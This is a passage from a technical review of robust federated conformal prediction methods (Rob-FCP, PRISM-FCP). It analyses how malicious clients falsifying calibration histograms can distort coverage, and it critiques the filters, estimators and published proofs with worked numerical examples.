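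The last condition is so strict that the theorem can't apply to Lari and colleagues' main experiment, which had 80 honest and 20 malicious clients, 100 bins and 1,000 calibration scores per client. At 95% confidence, even with a perfectly trained model and malicious clients that all report the same histogram, the proof requires the honest and false histograms to be at least 2.9 apart, but two histograms can be at most √2 (about 1.41) apart. Even if the false histograms were as far as possible from the honest ones, the condition would require about 4,300 scores per client. The filter still found all 20 malicious clients in the experiment.

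### How many bins

Wide bins blur the threshold and make false scores harder to detect. With too many bins, each holds so few scores that honest clients' histograms differ by chance. Kang and colleagues tested this on Tiny-ImageNet, with 40% of the clients adding random noise to their scores. Coverage was 71.8% with 2 bins, 88.8% with 10, 90.1% with 100, 90.7% with 1,000 and 80.3% with 10,000, against a target of 90%.

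The two failures need different explanations. Noisy reports raise the threshold, so noisy clients that the filter misses should not cause undercoverage. With two bins, the server probably placed the threshold inside a bin instead of at its upper edge. With 10,000 bins, detection must have been poor. Tiny-ImageNet has only 20,000 images outside its training set, so the whole federation had an average of at most two scores per bin. But poor detection does not explain why coverage fell below the target, and Kang and colleagues do not discuss the shortfall.

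Lari and colleagues counted detection errors on the superconductor data with 20 noisy clients out of 100. Averaged over four training settings, the filter missed 5.4 of the 20 noisy clients with 25 bins, 2.1 with 50, 0.5 with 100 and 0.06 with 200. Coverage was 90.7% with 25 bins and 90.0% with 200, so the missed clients had little effect on coverage in this test. They chose 100 bins as a compromise between detection and communication.

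Euclidean distance gets worse at detecting evenly spread false scores as the number of bins grows. When scores are spread over many bins, the histograms of two honest clients with n scores each are about √(2/n) apart, however many bins there are. But if a dishonest client spreads its false scores evenly, doubling the number of bins halves the difference in each bin and doubles the number of differences, so the distance caused by the false scores shrinks by a factor of √2. This doesn't happen when all the false scores fall in one bin, as they do in most of the published tests.

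Malicious clients can get lower suspicion scores than honest ones by agreeing on a false histogram that spreads its weight evenly over many bins. In an example with 100 clients, 1,000 scores each and 100 bins from 0 to 1, the 60 honest clients' scores are spread evenly over the lowest 25 bins. The 40 malicious clients all report the same histogram, with 80% of its weight spread over those 25 bins and 20% over the top 25. Two honest clients are then about 0.044 apart, an honest and a malicious client about 0.065, and two malicious clients 0. An honest client's suspicion score is about 0.044. A malicious client's is about 0.022, the average of 39 zeros and 20 distances of 0.065.

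Rob-FCP would keep all 40 malicious clients and discard 40 honest ones. In the retained pool, 13.3% of the scores would be false and higher than any honest score, so at a 90% target the threshold would fall among them, at 0.82 instead of 0.23. For a regression model, the intervals would be more than three times as wide as they should be. The malicious clients need to know roughly what an honest histogram looks like, which they can estimate from their own patients.

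The distance treats the bins as unrelated categories, so moving weight to the next bin counts as much as moving it to the far end of the range. The threshold depends on cumulative shares, and a server could compare those instead. If it used the largest gap between two clients' cumulative shares, honest clients in this example would differ by about 0.04 and a malicious client would differ from an honest one by 0.2. The malicious clients' suspicion scores would be about 0.07, higher than the honest clients' scores, so the server would find them.

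Kang and colleagues argue that a malicious client gains little by staying close to the honest ones, because a histogram close enough to pass Rob-FCP's filter can do only limited harm. They tested this by having malicious clients, who made up 10% to 40% of the total, copy the statistics of a randomly chosen honest client. Coverage on Tiny-ImageNet was between 88.3% and 91.4% without a defence and between 89.2% and 91.5% with Rob-FCP. This is a weak test of the argument, because a copied honest histogram hardly moves the threshold. In the example above, the false histogram is close to the honest ones in Euclidean distance but moves the threshold a long way.

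They also point out that a client may falsify only some of its scores. If the share each client could falsify were capped, a robust method might tolerate more than half the clients being malicious. But clients that falsify a small share are harder to find. Lari and colleagues saw this with random noise, which became harder to detect once its variance dropped to 0.2 or less.

### Other summaries and distances

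Kang and colleagues compared the histogram with two other ways of describing a client's scores. The histogram worked best in their test on Tiny-ImageNet, where 40% of the clients reported scores meant to reduce coverage.

Instead of a histogram, each client could fit a normal distribution to its scores and send the mean and variance. Scores are often far from normally distributed, so a threshold taken from the fitted curve can be wrong even if every client is honest. If 80% of the scores are 0.05 and 20% are 0.9, the mean is 0.22 and the standard deviation is 0.34, so the fitted curve's 90th percentile is 0.66. With that threshold, the prediction sets would cover 80% of cases instead of the intended 90%.

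The other alternative uses K-means, a clustering algorithm that groups the scores and represents each group by its centre. The centres show where a client's scores lie but not how many lie near each centre, and the threshold depends on those counts. Kang and colleagues also mention kernel density estimation, which replaces the bins with a smooth curve.

The choice of distance made little difference in the tests, which covered the sum of absolute differences, the Euclidean distance, the largest difference in any one bin, and cosine similarity (which compares the directions of two lists of shares). This is probably because all four easily separate histograms as different as those in the tests. All four also compare the histograms bin by bin, without using the order of the bins.

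### Attacks on the bin range

A classifier's scores usually lie between 0 and 1, which fixes the range of the bins. Regression scores have no such limit, so someone has to choose where the bins end. Lari and colleagues divide every score by a range set in a pilot round. That range is 1.1 times the largest score any client reports, so one client can control it.

Suppose the honest clients predict the critical temperatures of superconductors and their largest error is 100 kelvin. With 100 bins, each bin is 1.1 kelvin wide. If a malicious client reports an error of one million kelvin in the pilot round, each bin becomes 11,000 kelvin wide. Every honest score now falls in the first bin, so all honest histograms are (1, 0, 0, …, 0). If malicious clients then report errors of 10,000 kelvin, their histograms are the same. Every suspicion score is 0, so the server can only discard clients at random.

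Even if the server happened to remove every malicious client, a threshold taken from the histogram would be rounded up to the edge of the first bin, 11,000 kelvin. PRISM-FCP avoids this rounding by computing the threshold from a separate sketch of each client's unbinned scores, but the server still fails to detect the malicious clients. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server discards 20 at random, about 16 of the 80 it keeps are malicious. Their scores make up 20% of the pool, enough to set the threshold to 10,000 kelvin at a 90% coverage target.

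The separate sketch gives malicious clients another way to attack. The server filters clients by their histograms but computes the threshold from their sketches, and Lari and colleagues describe no check that the two agree. A malicious client could send a truthful histogram and a sketch full of enormous scores, and no choice of bins would reveal it. The server could prevent this by rebuilding the histogram from the sketch and rejecting clients whose reports don't match, or by using the histogram to compute the threshold too, as Rob-FCP does.

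Lari and colleagues recognise the danger to the range and list several remedies for real deployments:

- **A high quantile of the pilot scores instead of the maximum.** A single huge report no longer matters, but the counting argument for the threshold applies here too. Anyone with more than 1% of the pilot scores can push the 99th percentile as high as they like.
- **A range based on the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD).** The MAD is the median distance of the scores from their own median. If 40% of the pilot scores are enormous, the pooled median rises only to the 83rd percentile of the honest scores, so the range stays finite. If the same 40% are zero, the median falls to the 17th percentile, and the range may become too small.
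- **An overflow bin for everything above the range.** Huge scores then cannot stretch the other bins, but the server still has to choose where the overflow bin begins.

They do not report tests of these remedies. Their theory assumes that the range is fixed independently of the calibration scores, and they suggest a separate pilot set as one way to achieve this. This keeps the statistics valid, but it does not help if malicious clients contribute to the pilot set.

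### Results on five classification datasets

Kang and colleagues tested Rob-FCP on the same five datasets and with the same three attacks as the undefended method. For the four image datasets, they split each class among the clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how uneven the split is. The default value of 0.5 gives clients clearly different mixes of classes. For SHHS, which contains sleep recordings, they assigned patients to clients by the share of time each patient spent awake.

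For calibration and testing combined, SHHS had 2,543,550 half-minute recordings from 2,514 patients, while PathMNIST had only 7,180 tissue images. Kang and colleagues give the shares of malicious clients but not the total number of clients. One of their tests varies the assumed share in steps of five percentage points, which suggests 20 clients or a multiple of 20. With 20 clients, each would have at most 359 PathMNIST images.

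The table shows coverage and average set size for Rob-FCP with 40% malicious clients, a 90% target and uneven data.

| Dataset | Lowering reports | Raising reports | Noisy reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89.9% / 1.78 | 90.2% / 1.80 | 92.3% / 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.7% / 2.32 | 89.2% / 2.35 | 92.1% / 2.62 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 90.3% / 43.5 | 90.4% / 43.7 | 92.8% / 54.9 |
| SHHS | 90.1% / 1.37 | 90.1% / 1.37 | 90.0% / 1.36 |
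| PathMNIST | 90.0% / 1.36 | 90.0% / 1.34 | 92.6% / 1.59 |

When malicious clients reported scores at either extreme, the filter kept coverage within a percentage point of the target and set sizes within about 3% of those in a federation without malicious clients.

Noisy clients were harder to remove. On four of the five datasets, coverage stayed above 92%, so the server probably kept some of them. On MNIST the sets averaged 2.18 labels, compared with 2.23 without a defence and 1.83 without malicious clients, so Rob-FCP removed only a small part of the increase. On Tiny-ImageNet with 30% noisy clients, Rob-FCP did worse than no defence. Its coverage was 93.2% with 55.8 labels per set, compared with 92.3% and 52.2 without a defence. When all clients had the same mix of classes and up to 30% were noisy, Rob-FCP's coverage was between 89.2% and 90.9% on all five datasets. This suggests that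 differences between honest clients made the noisy ones harder to detect.

With 10% to 30% malicious clients, Rob-FCP's coverage was between 88.8% and 91.3% under lowering reports and between 87.5% and 91.3% under raising reports. The lowest value came from MNIST with uneven data and 30% malicious clients. Kang and colleagues give one figure per setting, without a measure of spread, so it is unclear whether the shortfall on MNIST was due to chance. On SHHS, which had plentiful calibration data, coverage was between 89.8% and 90.1% in all these tests, including those with noise.

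Rob-FCP also held up in the paper's tests on CIFAR-10 when APS (adaptive prediction sets) replaced the usual score. APS adds up the probabilities of all the answers that the model considers more likely than the candidate, plus a random fraction of the candidate's own probability.

Computing the threshold with Rob-FCP took between 0.22 seconds on SHHS and 0.56 seconds on Tiny-ImageNet, on a single graphics processor. The server compares every pair of clients, so the work grows with the square of their number. For 100 clients and 100 bins, it computes about half a million squared differences, and for 10,000 clients about five billion. The server only has to do this once, after training, but it could take a lot of computation in a federation of phones. Lari and colleagues suggest comparing each client with a random sample of others or with a few reference histograms, which would make the suspicion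 score less exact.

### Later tests on regression

The main later tests come from Lari and colleagues, who use the filter in their own method, so these tests aren't independent. In their conference paper, they simulated a linear regression with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 bins. The malicious clients reported all zeros, all ones, or random scores between 0.8 and 1, so the "random" attack also raised the threshold. Coverage with Rob-FCP was about 90%. Without a defense, coverage was about 93% when the malicious clients reported all ones. By the counting argument it should be 100%, which is the figure in their later article.

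In that article, Lari and colleagues reported that Rob-FCP's coverage, averaged over 100 repetitions, was 90.0% or 90.1% under all three attacks on the synthetic data, and 90.0% on the superconductor data. These figures probably describe the farthest-neighbour rule. On the superconductor data, their results for Rob-FCP and PRISM-FCP are identical when clients share the full model during training, as they would be if both methods used the same filter.

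Another experiment used a neural network trained to predict the release year of songs, with ten clients holding 6,371 calibration scores each. The server removed both malicious clients in every trial in which they reported extremely low or extremely high scores.

The filter performed worse in a test where the clients' inputs differed more and malicious clients also made small, hard-to-detect changes to the model during training. When the malicious clients then sent noisy calibration scores, Rob-FCP's coverage rose to 92.9%. With four other training methods and the same filter, coverage was between 95.2% and 96.0%.

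## Estimating how many clients are dishonest

Rob-FCP uses the number of honest clients, h, to compute the suspicion scores and to decide how many clients to keep, but h is rarely known in practice. Many methods that protect federated training have the same problem. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a method that works without an estimate of the number of compromised clients.

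### What a wrong number costs

Suppose four of the ten hospitals in the earlier example put all 200 of their scores in the top bin, and the other six are honest. If the server assumes two hospitals are dishonest, it ranks the hospitals correctly but discards only two of the four. The other two supply 400 of the remaining 1,600 scores, so at a 90% target the threshold rises to 1 and the prediction sets include every answer.

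If the server assumes six liars, it takes h to be four and averages over three neighbours. Each of the four identical liars is then compared only with the other three, so the liars look less suspicious than the honest hospitals, and the server keeps them and discards every honest hospital. Assuming five liars does much less harm. The server then averages over four neighbours, so every liar is compared with at least one honest hospital, and the server discards the four liars and one honest hospital.

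Overestimating the number of malicious clients is therefore safe when they all send the same extreme report, as long as the server still averages over at least b neighbours. A server that always assumes just under half of the clients are malicious meets this condition whenever honest clients are in the majority. But it discards almost half of the clients even when nobody is lying, starting with those whose patients are unusual.

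Kang and colleagues measured the harm from misestimating the number of malicious clients on Tiny-ImageNet, where those clients' reports lowered the threshold. Their caption gives the true share of malicious clients as both 40% and 25%. We can use the counting formula to determine which is right if the filter removes malicious clients before honest ones.

| Share the server assumed | Measured coverage | Labels per set | Formula, if 25% are malicious | Formula, if 40% are malicious |
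|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86.8% | 35.9 | 87.3% | 84.2% |
| 15% | 88.1% | 38.4 | 88.7% | 85.8% |
| 25% | 90.8% | 44.6 | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| 35% | 89.2% | 42.0 | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| 45% | 88.0% | 38.0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The true share of dishonest clients was almost certainly 25%. Coverage peaks when the server assumes that share, and at lower assumed shares the measured coverage stays within a percentage point of the formula. At higher assumed shares, the server discards honest clients, and coverage falls by up to 2.8 points. Kang and colleagues attribute this drop to a shift in the calibration data away from the true population. The discarded clients probably had harder classes and higher scores, which would explain why the threshold fell.

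This test understates the harm of underestimating the share of malicious clients, because those clients only tried to lower the threshold. If they had tried to raise it, assuming that 15% of clients were malicious would have left them with 11.8% of the pool, enough to make every prediction set include every label at a 90% target. Assuming 20% would have left them with 6.3%, and coverage would have risen to 96%.

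Kang and colleagues also prove a coverage bound for a server that overestimates the number of honest clients as h′ when it is h. The bound assumes that all clients hold equally many scores and that all honest clients share one distribution. Apart from sampling and sketching errors, it allows coverage to differ from the target by up to 1 − h/h′ in either direction, which is the share of false scores left in the pool. With 15 honest clients out of 20 and h′ = 19, the bound guarantees only 69% coverage, while the counting formula gives a worst case of 87.3%.

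One step of the proof subtracts a term that it should add, which would make an average distance negative with unlimited data. The result still holds in that limit, because honest histograms are then identical and, since b < h, every liar except the h′ − h closest has a higher suspicion score than the honest clients. The filter therefore keeps no more liars than the bound allows.

### Rob-FCP's estimator

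Rob-FCP's estimator looks for the point in the ranking where clients stop resembling the ones before them. It works as follows.

1. The server starts with a guess for h, such as half the clients, rounded up. It computes suspicion scores with this guess and ranks the clients from least to most suspicious.
2. For each group size z, it fits a multivariate normal distribution to the first z histogram summaries. This gives a mean μ(z) and a covariance matrix Σ(z), which records how much the bins' shares vary and how they vary together.
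3. It computes how well this distribution fits the clients inside the group compared with those outside:

   D(z) = (1/z) Σ_{k ≤ z} log p(v_k) − (1/(K − z)) Σ_{k > z} log p(v_k),

   where p is the fitted density and k is a client's place in the ranking.
4. It takes the z with the largest D(z) as its estimate of h, and K − z as its estimate of b. It can repeat the steps with this estimate as the new guess.

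When z = K, no clients are outside the group, so the second term divides by zero. The formula therefore can't return "no malicious clients" without a special rule for that case.

The log-likelihood of a normal distribution is a constant minus half the squared distance from the mean, measured in units of the distribution's spread. The constant cancels in D(z), so D(z) is half the difference between the average squared distance outside the group and the average inside it. When the distribution is fitted to the group, the inside average always equals the number of dimensions. The estimator therefore picks the group that gives the left-out clients the largest average squared distance.

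This favours groups that are too small. Suppose ten hospitals with 1,000 scores each use two bins, so that the share of scores in the upper bin describes each histogram. The six honest hospitals report 18%, 19%, 20%, 20%, 21% and 22%, which is about the variation expected from chance, and the four liars report 100%. With an initial guess of five, the ranking starts with the two hospitals at 20%, moves to those with shares further from 20%, and ends with the liars. The table shows 2D(z) for three ways of choosing the mean and variance.

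| Group size z | Fitted to the group | Fitted, with 0.001 added to the variance | Actual mean and variance of the honest hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | undefined | 320 | 1,920 |
| 3 | 16,600 | 361 | 2,190 |
| 4 | 8,540 | 406 | 2,560 |
| 5 | 4,970 | 468 | 3,070 |
| 6 | 3,840 | 548 | 3,840 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 3,290 |

The formula as published is undefined for the first two hospitals, because they are identical and their variance is zero. Among the groups where it is defined, it selects three, but the correct answer is six. The first three hospitals are so alike that their fitted variance is tiny, which makes the other hospitals look extremely distant.

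The formula fails when the covariance matrix is singular, meaning that it has no inverse, and this happens more often with more bins. The shares in a histogram add up to one, so the matrix is always singular unless one bin is dropped. Even then, the histograms of z clients can vary in at most z − 1 directions, so the matrix is still singular if more than z − 1 bins remain. With 100 bins and 20 clients, the matrix is singular for every group size.

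A common remedy is to add a small number to each variance, but the answer can depend on that number. In the example, adding 0.001 gives the correct answer, six, but adding 0.0001 gives two. Kang and colleagues do not describe a remedy in their paper, so anyone reusing the estimator should check their published code for one.

When bins far outnumber clients, a very small added number can work well. The fitted distribution then has no spread of its own in most directions, so the estimator measures every left-out client's deviation against the same tiny number. Extreme liars deviate much more than honest clients, so the average deviation of the left-out clients is highest when all of them are liars. This may be why the estimator did well in the published tests.

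### What the theorem guarantees

Kang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the estimator finds exactly b malicious clients (their Theorem 2). It assumes that the honest histograms are independent draws from one normal distribution whose covariance matrix Σ has an inverse. The initial guess g must satisfy b < g ≤ h, and half the clients, rounded up, always does if honest clients are in the majority. The bound is

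P(correct count) ≥ 1 − [(3g − b − 2)/(g − b)]² T/d² − 2(K + h)κT/d².

Here d is the distance from the honest mean to the nearest malicious histogram, and T is the sum of the variances of the bins' shares, which is at most 1/n for clients with n scores. κ is the ratio of the honest histograms' variances in their most and least variable directions. The first subtracted term accounts for errors in the ranking and the second for errors in the count.

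The bound is strong when every dishonest client is far from the honest mean, honest clients hold many scores, and the initial guess is close to h. For the ten hospitals with four bins, dropping the first bin gives κ = 5.2, and with g = 5 the theorem guarantees a correct count with probability at least 53%. With 1,000 scores per hospital instead of 200, the probability is at least 91%. Dropping the last bin instead loses no information, but the bound with 200 scores is then below zero and guarantees nothing.

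Finer histograms weaken the bound because they increase κ. If one bin holds 30% of the honest scores and another holds 0.1%, κ is at least 210. If honest scores can never fall into a particular bin, that bin has zero variance and the matrix is singular again.

The distance d depends on the nearest malicious client, so a single malicious client that reports an almost honest histogram makes the guarantee empty, even if that client does little damage. The theorem also doesn't help in the earlier 100-client example, where the malicious clients spread their false scores over many bins. Those clients rank ahead of the honest ones, so every group the estimator considers starts with malicious clients.

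The proof has another gap because it evaluates D(z) with the true mean and covariance of the honest histograms, as in the last column of the table, whereas the estimator has to fit them. Even with the true values, the theorem fails if some dishonest clients are much more extreme than others.

Suppose two of the four dishonest hospitals report (0, 0, 0, 1) and the other two report (0.375, 0.225, 0.1125, 0.2875), which is a quarter of the way from the honest histogram to (0, 0, 0, 1). The initial ranking correctly puts the honest hospitals first, then the two mild liars, then the two extreme ones. If an extreme liar's squared distance is 1, a mild liar's is 1/16, and with plenty of data an honest hospital's is close to 0. In these units, 2D(z) is (1/16 + 1/16 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.53 for a group of six and 1 − (2/16)/8 = 0.98 for a group of eight, so the estimator counts the two mild liars as honest.

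More data would not correct this mistake, although the theorem's bound approaches 100% as the hospitals' samples grow. Kang and colleagues derive the probability of counting too few honest clients. Contrary to their claim, a similar derivation does not work for counting too many, because moving mild liars into the group raises the average distance of those outside. In the example, the top bin would hold 10.9% of the retained scores, so at a 90% target the threshold would rise to 1. An estimator that fits the distribution may avoid this error, because the mild liars would widen the fitted spread.

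### Rob-FCP's results with an unknown number

Kang and colleagues report that the estimated number of malicious clients was close to the actual number. Their full results, on five datasets with 10% to 40% malicious clients, include coverage and set size but not the estimates. The table shows the results on four of these datasets with 40% malicious clients and uneven data.

| Dataset | Lowering reports | Raising reports | Noisy reports |
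|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.1% / 1.93 | 91.0% / 1.91 | 92.9% / 2.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% / 2.27 | 88.8% / 2.20 | 92.3% / 2.64 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 90.6% / 45.2 | 90.3% / 42.6 | 93.7% / 59.6 |
| SHHS | 90.2% / 1.36 | 90.4% / 1.38 | 90.3% / 1.37 |

When malicious clients lower or raise their reported scores, these figures are close to those for a server that knew how many clients were malicious. On the same four datasets, coverage under these two attacks stayed between 88.1% and 92.0% for every share of malicious clients tested, whether the data was split evenly or unevenly among clients.

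The tests with raising reports are the best evidence for the estimator. By the counting formula, coverage of 92% means that at most about 2% of the scores in the retained pool are false, so the server must have removed nearly all the malicious clients, though it may also have discarded some honest ones. The tests with lowering reports are less informative, because missing a few malicious clients would reduce coverage by less than a percentage point.

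Noise remained the hardest case. On Tiny-ImageNet, the prediction sets averaged 59.6 labels, compared with 54.9 when the server knew the number of malicious clients and 61.5 without a defence.

### A cutoff based on the median

Lari and colleagues avoid estimating b. When the number is unknown, PRISM-FCP takes the median share in each bin across all clients and uses these medians as a reference histogram. It then measures each client's Euclidean distance m_k to this reference and discards clients whose distance is unusually large. In the usual form of this rule, with their settings, a client stays if

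m_k ≤ median(m) + 2.5 × 1.4826 × MAD(m),

where MAD is the median absolute deviation of the distances. For normally distributed values, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation, so the cutoff is 2.5 standard deviations above the median. Medians ignore how extreme a minority's values are, so liars can't move the cutoff without limit while they make up less than half of the clients.

The median rule has no quota, so it can keep every client if they all look alike. In the 100-client example, Rob-FCP kept all 40 liars and the threshold rose from 0.23 to 0.82. Under the median rule, the liars are about 0.041 from the reference and the honest clients about 0.043, because the 40 identical histograms pull the medians towards themselves. The server therefore cannot detect the liars, but it also keeps the honest clients. A fifth of the scores the liars report are false high scores, so these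 make up 8% of the pool, and the threshold rises only to about 0.245.

Clients that report extreme false scores could do more damage if they escaped detection, but their histograms are easy to separate from honest ones. Lari and colleagues tested the rule on synthetic data with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, under all three calibration attacks. It found every malicious client and wrongly discarded about one honest client on average, and coverage stayed at 90%. When b was known, the filter made no errors. Lari and colleagues report no test of the rule with a larger share of malicious clients or on their real datasets, where honest clients' histograms may differ more from one another.

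## The coverage guaranteed after suspected clients are removed

A malicious client with an ordinary-looking histogram will pass Rob-FCP's filter and take the place of an honest one. Lari and colleagues' theorem assumes conditions strict enough for the filter to remove every malicious client. Kang and colleagues' Theorem 1 instead bounds how far the surviving malicious clients can move the coverage, so its guarantee does not depend on a perfect filter.

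### How much harm a survivor can do

Suppose false scores make up a share s of the scores that the server keeps. Let δ be the L1 distance between the false histogram and the honest one, which is the sum of the absolute differences between matching bins. The pooled histogram is a mixture of the two, so its L1 distance from the honest histogram is sδ. Both histograms add up to one, so any extra weight that one has in some bins is missing from its others. The shares of scores up to any bin edge can therefore differ by at most half the distance. Coverage for honest clients' patients shifts by at most

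sδ/2,

plus sampling error and the error from the width of the bins.

For example, if the honest histogram is (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) and the false one is (0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10), then δ = 0.1. If 40% of the kept scores are false, the pooled histogram is (0.48, 0.30, 0.15, 0.07). A threshold at the upper edge of the third bin covers 93% of the pooled scores but 95% of the honest ones. The shift of 0.02 equals 0.4 × 0.1/2.

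Without a filter, δ can be as large as 2. A filter limits δ because clients have to resemble the honest ones to pass. In the earlier example with 100 clients, all 40 malicious clients passed with a false histogram at δ = 0.4 and made up two-thirds of the kept pool. The limit on the shift was then 0.133, more than the 0.1 needed to raise coverage from 90% to 100%, and the threshold did rise above every honest score. A guarantee therefore requires a bound on how far the histogram of a client that passes the filter can be from the honest ones.

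### Theorem 1

The theorem assumes that b is below h, that the server knows h, and that each honest client's scores are independent draws from that client's own distribution. These distributions may differ. The heterogeneity σ is the largest L1 distance between the true histograms of two honest clients, meaning the histograms they would have with unlimited data. Let n_min be the number of scores at the smallest honest client, and N_mal the total number held by malicious clients (n_b and N_m in the paper). With probability at least 1 − β, coverage differs from 1 − α by no more than the sum of three penalties:

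- sampling penalty = r × [1 + (N_mal/n_min) × 2/(1 − b/h)], where r = Hz/(2√n_min)
- heterogeneity penalty = (N_mal/n_min) × σ/(1 − b/h)
- sketching penalty = (εn_min + 1)/(n_min + h) below the target, and ε + h/(n_min + h) above it

The sampling penalty comes from chance variation in the honest histograms. Here r bounds how far an honest histogram can be from its true shape, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability β/(2Hh). The "1" in the brackets accounts for the honest clients' errors. The rest accounts for malicious clients, which can report histograms further from the truth without standing out when honest histograms are noisy.

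The heterogeneity penalty arises for a similar reason. If honest hospitals treat different patients, their histograms differ even with unlimited data, which makes malicious clients harder to detect.

The sketching penalty is the rounding error ε from the width of the bins, plus a small correction for finite samples. Kang and colleagues point out that using fewer bins reduces the sampling penalty, because r grows with the number of bins H, but increases ε.

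### The proof in three steps

The proof first shows that honest histograms are close to their true shapes. With n scores, the share in one bin rarely differs from its true probability by more than z/(2√n). Each of the h honest clients has H bins, so allowing each bin a probability of β/(Hh) of a larger error keeps the total probability of any such error at most β. Adding the errors over one client's H bins gives an L1 distance of at most r from its true histogram, so two honest histograms are at most 2r + σ apart. With 60 honest clients, 1,000 scores each, ten bins and β = 0.05, z is 3.93, each bin's share is accurate to within 6.2 percentage points, and r is 0.62.

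Kang and colleagues use a normal approximation for the bin counts, which is inaccurate for nearly empty bins. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this approximation but would increase r by about 14% in this example.

The next step limits how far a survivor can be from the honest clients. If a malicious client passes the filter, the server must have discarded an honest client whose suspicion score was at least as high. An honest client's suspicion score is at most 2r + σ, because it has h − 1 other honest clients within that distance. The survivor's score is therefore also at most 2r + σ. That score is an average over h − 1 neighbours, at least h − b of them honest. If all of these honest neighbours were too far away, the average would exceed its limit. At least one of them must therefore lie within

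(2r + σ) × (h − 1)/(h − b)

of the survivor. With 90 honest and 10 malicious clients, the multiplier is 1.1, and with 60 and 40 it is 2.95.

The last step converts the distance between histograms into an error in coverage. The server reads the threshold from the pooled histogram, but the true honest histogram determines how many new patients that threshold covers. Kang and colleagues add up the absolute differences in all the bins below the threshold, which gives sδ, twice as large as the necessary sδ/2. They also swap the pooled and true histograms in one inequality, but this doesn't affect the result because the distance is the same in both directions.

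### What the confidence level refers to

The probability 1 − β is over the honest clients' calibration data. With β = 0.05, every honest histogram is accurate enough for the proof to work in at least 95% of calibration runs, and in those runs coverage for new patients stays within the bounds. The usual conformal guarantee instead averages over calibration runs. If the lower bound were 88%, average coverage could be as low as 0.95 × 88%, or 83.6%, because the theorem gives no bound for the remaining 5% of runs. A smaller β increases the sampling penalty only modestly. In the example with 60 honest clients, β = 0.001 raises z from 3.93 to 4.79 and the penalty by 22%.

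The coverage guarantee holds even if malicious clients see every honest report before choosing their own, because the proof covers all possible false reports as long as the honest histograms are accurate.

The guarantee is narrower than the theorem suggests. The test population includes malicious clients' patients, but the proof compares the pooled histogram only with the average over honest clients and assumes nothing about the true scores of malicious clients' patients. If malicious hospitals treat 40% of the patients and the prediction sets miss the true label for all of those patients, 90% coverage for the others means only 54% coverage overall.

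The theorem also covers only false calibration reports, so it assumes that the model scores each new case correctly. *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (2026), on language models that retrieve documents from several parties, points out that Rob-FCP and PRISM-FCP do not protect the scores at query time.

### The size of the published bound

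For 100 clients with 1,000 scores each, 40 of them malicious, ten bins and β = 0.05, the sampling penalty is

0.622 × (1 + 40 × 6) ≈ 150.

Coverage is a probability, so with a target of 0.9, a penalty is too large to be informative if it exceeds 0.9 in the lower bound or 0.1 in the upper bound. This bound therefore guarantees nothing, even if all honest clients have identical patients.

Most of the excess comes from a single step. The proof first multiplies each surviving client's distance by its share of the kept scores. Kang and colleagues then replace the malicious clients' share with N_mal/n_min, the ratio of all malicious scores to the scores of the smallest honest client. This is a valid upper bound, but a share cannot exceed 1, and the ratio here is 40. With equal sample sizes, the malicious clients can hold at most b/h of the kept scores, which is two-thirds. Using this share and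 the exact multiplier of 2.95 reduces the penalty to 0.622 × 4.93 ≈ 3.1, which is 49 times smaller but still too large to guarantee any coverage.

The factor H in r also weakens the guarantee. It appears because the proof adds up the errors of all the bins. Appendix D of the paper gives a version based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits the error in all of a sample's cumulative shares at once. This version replaces r by H√(ln(2h/β)/(2n_min)). In the example this gives 0.624, slightly worse than the original 0.622. With 100 bins it would be about 11% better.

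Even this gain is doubtful. The share in one bin is the difference between two cumulative shares, so its error can be twice the DKW limit, and the appendix omits this factor. The exponent in the appendix also has the number of bins where the sample size should be, although later lines use the correct value.

The DKW inequality would be more useful with the alternative filter from the earlier 100-client example, which compares clients by the largest gap between their cumulative shares. The second step of the proof works for this distance too, and the gap limits the coverage error directly. With equal sample sizes and identical honest distributions, the sampling penalty becomes

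√(ln(2h/β)/(2n)) × [1 + 2(b/h)(h − 1)/(h − b)].

The number of bins no longer appears, so the server could use thousands of them and make the rounding error negligible.

The table compares these penalties for 100 clients with 1,000 scores each, ten bins and β = 0.05. The last column gives the largest loss of coverage that clients can cause by reporting falsely low scores when the server uses no filter. This loss is calculated from the counting formula and leaves out sampling error.

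| Malicious clients | Published penalty | Using the largest possible share | Filter on cumulative shares | Loss without a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 34 | 1.05 | 0.105 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 67 | 1.56 | 0.156 | 0.043 |
| 40 | 150 | 3.07 | 0.308 | 0.067 |

Even the filter's smallest penalty is larger than the loss without a filter, so none of these bounds shows that filtering protects against undercoverage. In the worst case, all 40 malicious clients pass the filter and hold two-thirds of the kept scores. The counting formula then gives 70% coverage, compared with 83.3% if the server had kept every client.

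The filter is more useful against inflated scores than deflated ones, because without it, malicious clients holding more than 10% of the scores can make every prediction set include every possible label. The filter can rule this out at a 90% target only if the penalty is below 0.1. With 10,000 scores per client, the cumulative filter would keep coverage below 92.5% with 10 malicious clients, 93.3% with 20 and 94.9% with 30, apart from rounding.

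With 40 malicious clients, the published formula requires about nine billion scores per client for a penalty of 0.05. Using the largest possible share reduces this to 3.8 million, and filtering on cumulative shares reduces it to about 38,000.

### The claim that the bound is tight

Kang and colleagues nevertheless describe their bound as tight, based on a plot for Tiny-ImageNet that compares the upper and lower bounds with the coverage measured when malicious clients sent noisy scores. They do not state the number of clients, the sample sizes or the number of bins behind the plot, so readers cannot recompute it from the paper.

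Tiny-ImageNet has only 20,000 images outside the training set, which still limits the coverage the formula can guarantee. A malicious share of 40% requires at least five clients. If five clients held 4,000 images each, leaving none for testing, the sampling penalty at 95% confidence would be 0.54 with two bins and 3.2 with ten. With 20 clients holding 1,000 images each and 100 bins, it would be above 300.

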